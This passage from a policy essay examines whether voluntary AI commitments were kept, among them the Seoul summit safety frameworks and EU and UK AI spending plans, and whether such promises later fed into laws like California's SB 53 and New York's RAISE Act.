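At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a narrower promise. According to Tech Monitor, each would publish a framework for judging the risks of its most powerful models and stop developing any model whose risks it could not reduce. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The British government added more signatories to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit began.

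The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, checked the results nine days after the deadline. It found that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to meet some part of the promise. Its grades partly reflect its own view of what a good framework contains, so they are easier to dispute than a finding that a company published no framework. Some companies were late rather than unwilling; xAI, for example, had only a draft in February but published a finished framework in August.

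Still, the Seoul promise to publish a framework was much easier to check than the one on society's greatest challenges, because anyone could look at a company's website on the day of the deadline and see whether it had done so. The promise to stop developing a dangerous model is harder to check, because outsiders rarely learn about models that a company considered too risky, or that it should have stopped developing but didn't.

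### What official auditors found

Auditors can inspect a government's internal records, which academics usually can't. In *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), the European Court of Auditors examined the Commission's AI plans of 2018 and 2021 and its research funding from 2014 to 2022.

The European Commission kept its promise to spend €1.5 billion on AI research and innovation in 2018–2020. It also promised €1 billion a year from 2021, but its new research programme started late. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) puts the resulting underspend at €600 million, more than half of one year's target.

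More seriously, the auditors found that nobody could tell what the money had achieved, even where the Commission had kept its spending promise in full. The Commission had set no performance targets for AI in the EU as a whole, did not monitor what the research projects contributed, and only partly checked whether anyone used the results. Its wider target was €20 billion a year in public and private investment, but member states had not agreed on how much each would contribute.

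In *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* (March 2024), Britain's National Audit Office found similar gaps at an earlier stage, in a draft strategy for using AI in public services. The draft did not yet specify who was responsible for delivering it, how the government would pay for it or how to measure success. These omissions matter more than vague wording about benefits, because without someone responsible or a budget, nobody can be held to account if the benefits don't arrive.

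The sums at stake have since grown, and the government now expects digital technology and AI to save £45 billion a year, about £650 for each person in Britain. *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office thinks departments must plan their workforces better to secure these savings. The £45 billion is a forecast and does not show that any savings have been made. The government's own review of its AI Opportunities Action Plan counts the recommendations met but does not measure what people gained from them.

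Audits usually appear years after the promise, and public auditors have no general right to inspect private developers. The European audit, for example, could not show whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

### Do vague promises matter?

A sceptic could conclude that vague promises are empty. If 68 of 74 strategies endorse ethical AI, endorsing it doesn't distinguish a careful government from a careless one. Wang and colleagues found some commitments so vague that they question whether high-level promises mean anything. Empty promises can also do harm, because a company that signs one may look responsible without changing its conduct. The Midas Project complains of companies "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they don't keep.

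One reply is that even a vague promise gives other people a standard to judge by. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies only because those companies had signed a text. Journalists and opposition politicians can do the same with a national strategy. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that a bold promise can quickly put pressure on leaders to deliver, but that the pressure is mainly to invest in AI, and the spending may lock a country into one path. A government could satisfy that pressure by building data centres that do little for the public.

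Vague promises are harder for courts to enforce. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, but it has to show that a particular statement was misleading. A false claim to have tested a model might qualify, but a promise to help with society's greatest challenges almost certainly wouldn't, because the company could cite any small grant as proof that it had helped.

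The reply is strongest for later legislators, and the promise to publish safety frameworks is a fair test of it. Companies made that promise in Seoul in May 2024, and many fell short in February 2025. That September, California's SB 53 required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The statute's opening findings state that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported enough to protect the public. California's legislators therefore used both the promise and the companies' failure to keep it. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) cites as a law requiring frameworks for frontier models.

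South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, also has binding rules now. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers safety, transparency and user protection, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. But Korean legislators had been debating AI bills before the summit, so the companies' promise probably contributed little to the law.

Promises of this kind have failed to become law elsewhere. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues. Congress never passed such a law, and in 2026 several of the same companies signed another voluntary text, the White House Accord. In 2023, Canada's government asked companies to sign a voluntary code on generative AI as a stopgap until Parliament passed Bill C-27. Canadian critics, like those in California, could point to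 a signed promise, but Parliament never passed the bill.

The parts of the White House commitments that now have some counterpart in law are also nearly all about protection. Examples include the EU's rules on testing, security and deepfake labels, though the companies' promises had less influence on these because the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the companies made them. Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to work on cancer or climate change, or to help citizens understand AI. Legislators could fairly easily turn the Seoul promise into a duty, because a company either publishes a framework or doesn't. Requiring work on society's greatest challenges would be harder, because legislators would have to decide how much a developer owes the public, and the 2023 commitments contain no figure to start from.
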